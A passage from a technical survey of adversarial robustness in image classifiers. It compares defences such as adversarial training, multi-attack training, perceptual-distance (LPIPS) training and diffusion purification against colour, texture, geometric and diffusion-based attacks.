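In these results, defences against pixel noise also gave some protection against other attacks. Training with a small ℓ∞ limit tripled the mean score on the unforeseen attacks and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three points. However, raising the limit from 4 to 16 improved the score against ℓ∞ noise and lowered the mean score on the unforeseen attacks. Testing only with ℓ∞ noise would therefore have made the network trained with the higher limit look more robust.

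ℓ2 training gave the best results of any single kind and helped against every attack except fog, but it cost about ten points of ordinary accuracy. Its mean score of 50.7 is also far below the specialists' scores on their own attacks, which were all above 80.

Some methods other than adversarial training helped a little, with almost no loss of accuracy. AugMix, which mixes simple, randomly edited copies of each training picture, raised a ResNet-50's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2. Training on about a billion pictures raised a larger network's score from 13.4 to 19.0. Geirhos and colleagues' repainted ImageNet, which makes networks rely less on texture, raised the ResNet-50's score only from 13.2 to 14.6.

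All six attacks alter an existing photograph, so the scores give no direct evidence of robustness to unusual camera positions, painted objects or images that a generator makes from scratch.

### Colour, texture and diffusion attacks

Jiang and colleagues tested several later attacks on a vision transformer that had trained on adversarial images, presumably with a pixel limit. All the attacks used an ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B, as the surrogate. The table gives error rates in per cent, with the average over nine undefended classifiers for comparison:

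| Attack | Undefended classifiers | Adversarially trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Texture (tAdv) | 24.5 | 11.3 |
| Recolouring through hints (cAdv) | 24.6 | 20.6 |
| ColorFool | 23.7 | 31.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | 35.4 | 35.8 |
| ACA | 58.7 | 51.1 |
| APA, full gradient | 74.8 | 42.1 |

Adversarial training more than halved the errors caused by the texture attack but did not help against ColorFool or Natural Color Fool. Bhattad and colleagues' transfer tests showed a similar difference between texture and colour. This fits the suspicion that tAdv's changes are partly pixel noise. The large drop for APA suggests that APA also relies partly on fine changes that adversarial training suppresses.

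These rates probably overstate the protection, because the images came from an ordinary network and the attackers never optimised them against the defended one. When Song and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks directly, their generated images succeeded more than 84% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues also tested two networks whose training was meant to reduce their reliance on texture. APA's images fooled them 72% and 76% of the time, about as often as they fooled the undefended classifiers.

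### Training on several kinds of attack at once

If protection against one kind of attack does not carry over to others, a defender can include every kind in training. Tramèr and Boneh compared two ways of doing so. In the "max" strategy, the defender applies every attack to each training picture and trains on the version with the highest loss. In the "avg" strategy, the defender trains on all the versions. Either way, training time grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

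Tramèr and Boneh first proved that some kinds of robustness conflict, at least on artificial data. Each example in their task has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong clue x₀ that usually equals y, and d weak clues. Each weak clue is a random number with standard deviation 1 and mean yη, where η is tiny. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the sum of the weak clues for a positive example has mean 300 and standard deviation 100, so its sign is almost always right.

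An ℓ∞ attacker who subtracts 0.06 from every clue moves this sum to about −300 but barely changes x₀. An ℓ1 attacker, who can spread a total change of 2 over all the clues, can barely change the sum but can flip x₀ from +1 to −1. The ℓ1 attacker can therefore fool a classifier that uses x₀, and the ℓ∞ attacker can fool one that uses the sum. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

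A similar result holds for ℓ∞ noise and movement. If the clues are arranged in a grid, like pixels, a shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move x₀ to any of 49 places, where the classifier cannot easily find it among the weak clues. A classifier that ignores those 49 places withstands the shift but is fooled by ℓ∞ noise. The bound on the average error is slightly below 50% and approaches 50% as the number of places grows. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real photographs are far more complicated than this task, so the proofs do not show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

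On real data the conflict was milder. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on ℓ∞ noise of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy against that noise, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose between noise and movement for each picture. A network trained only on movement scored zero against this attacker. The "max" strategy reached 65.7%, about five points below the 71.0% that would be possible without conflict. On MNIST, "max" reached 83.8%, where 91.4% would be possible without conflict. Its accuracy on unaltered digits was 98.9%, compared with 99.4% for ordinary training. The "avg" strategy did almost as well as "max" on both datasets.

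Models remain vulnerable to an attacker who mixes the kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the budget between them, for example by combining half the usual noise with a rotation of up to 15 degrees and a shift of up to 1.5 pixels. Accuracy dropped from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. This attacker never has the full allowance of both, unlike Engstrom and colleagues' combined attacker.

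Mixing two kinds of pixel noise, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. In a linear classifier, the effect of noise is proportional to its size, so half of one noise plus half of another has no more effect than the stronger one alone. The effect of moving the image is not proportional in this way. In the artificial task, even a small shift can hide the strong clue and leave most of the noise budget for the weak ones.

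Training on several attacks can also make a network look more robust than it is. An MNIST network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise seemed to resist all three, but had only 52% accuracy against attacks that do not use gradients. It had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so small changes to them do not affect the network's output, and the gradient there is zero. A larger change to a few pixels would cross the threshold, but a zero gradient cannot guide a search to it. Any test of whether robustness carries over to a second attack can be misleading in the same way, if that attack fails only because its search misses adversarial images that exist.

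### Training within a perceptual distance

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* tries to avoid the list of attacks by changing the distance. It replaces the pixel limit with a limit on LPIPS, the distance between two images in a trained network's features. The attacker maximises

L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with LPIPS(x, x′) ≤ ε,

and the defender trains on the resulting images. One such limit can cover a little noise, a small warp and a slight change of colour, and mixtures of the three, without anyone having to name them. The paper argues that its limit closely approximates the set of all changes that fool a classifier and that people cannot see, and that its training protects against unforeseen kinds of attack.

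How much this training lowers accuracy on unaltered images probably depends on how loose the limit is, as with pixel noise. In Kang and colleagues' test, training with the loosest ℓ∞ limit lowered it by 16 points.

There are also two objections to the distance itself. It is meant to cover changes that people cannot see, so it leaves out a visibly turned bus or a cat with elephant skin, even though people would still label both correctly. LPIPS may also not match what people see. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, cAdv's recoloured images had an average LPIPS of 0.15 and ACA's had 0.37, so cAdv's should look much closer to the originals. But in Fazlija and colleagues' study, people rated cAdv's images as more obviously modified than ACA's. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Fazlija and colleagues attacked a more robust network and their participants did not see the originals.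 Still, a limit of 0.15 would allow many of cAdv's images and exclude most of ACA's.

### Purifying the input with a diffusion model

A defender can also clean each image before classifying it, without changing the classifier. DiffPure, the defence that Dai and colleagues attacked, does this by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. The noise follows the formula used in the model's training, and the step t at which it stops sets āₜ, which determines how much of the image survives. If āₜ is 0.9, the image keeps 95% of its strength, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about ten times a pixel limit of 8/255. The model learned to denoise ordinary photographs, so it tends to replace fine detail, including any attack noise, with detail typical of photographs. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much can erase the object. A new sky colour or a smooth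 change of shape should mostly survive, because the image still looks like an ordinary photograph.

Jiang and colleagues placed the purifier DiffPure in front of an Inception-v3 network trained on adversarial images. The table gives the percentage of images the network misclassified with and without DiffPure. DiffPGD adds limited pixel noise to a photograph and then passes it through a diffusion model.

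| Attack | Without DiffPure | With DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| Recolouring through hints (cAdv) | 19.9 | 32.9 |
| Natural Color Fool | 27.4 | 39.6 |
| DiffPGD | 32.1 | 27.4 |
| ACA | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| APA, full gradient | 72.5 | 71.2 |

Purification lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by nearly nine points. It helped only against DiffPGD, the attack that starts from pixel noise, and hardly changed the result for APA. The colour attacks succeeded more often with the purifier than without it, largely because the purifier itself causes errors.

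Pan and colleagues, whose IDATA images mostly survived DiffPure, also tested three other purifiers, using images optimised against the classifier behind the purifier. Across all four, purification cut the success rate of an ordinary pixel attack by 40 to 60 percentage points, cAdv's by 23 to 40 and IDATA's by only 5 to 8. cAdv's success rate may have fallen more here than in Jiang and colleagues' test because its images were tuned to this one classifier, and purification can easily disrupt such tuning.

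In both tests, the attackers optimised their images without the purifier. An attacker who knows about it could compute gradients through its denoising steps and average them over many random draws of the noise, as Athalye and colleagues' EOT does over random transformations. This takes a lot of memory, but the memory-saving methods that diffusion attacks already use might make it feasible.

Because the attacks were not adapted to the purifier, the results are stronger evidence of its failures than of its successes. APA and IDATA beat it without being adapted to it, and well-adapted versions should do at least as well. The pixel attack does much worse against the purifier, but this shows only that purification stops an attacker who does not know about it.

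### A longer list or a better measure

Defenders can respond to these gaps by listing more kinds of change or by looking for one measure of how similar images look to people. Each entry in a list is precise. For example, a program can search a rotation range of 30 degrees, and a certificate can cover it. Defenders can also choose entries to fit the setting, since a camera on a factory line may see parts in any position but never in new colours. Training on worst-case movements and viewpoints has protected against those attacks much better than training on pixel noise.

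However, training on a list of attacks protects mainly against those attacks. Each added attack lengthens training, and combinations of the listed changes can still fool the classifier. Kang and colleagues' held-out attacks test how well a defence works against attacks outside its list, but only until defenders train on those attacks too.

A single measure of perceptual similarity would cover mixtures of attacks and changes that nobody has thought of, and give researchers one number to compare. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Any practical measure will therefore be wrong about some images, and attackers can search for them. This search is easier with LPIPS because a network computes it.

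As a compromise, Engstrom and colleagues suggest counting two images as similar if they differ only by a small rotation or shift and a small pixel distance. This makes sense for a finished photograph, because the rotations and shifts cover the most common movements and the pixel distance covers the small changes that remain. The mixed attacks show that the defender would have to train on noise and movement together, not on each separately.

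Both approaches need an original image to transform or to measure from, so neither covers images generated from random numbers. For such images, Song and colleagues call for classifiers that cope better with unfamiliar inputs, or for methods that reliably detect when an input differs from the training data. Detection would let a classifier decline to answer, as Brown and colleagues' contest allows. Detection becomes harder as generators improve, because they are trained to produce images that resemble real ones.
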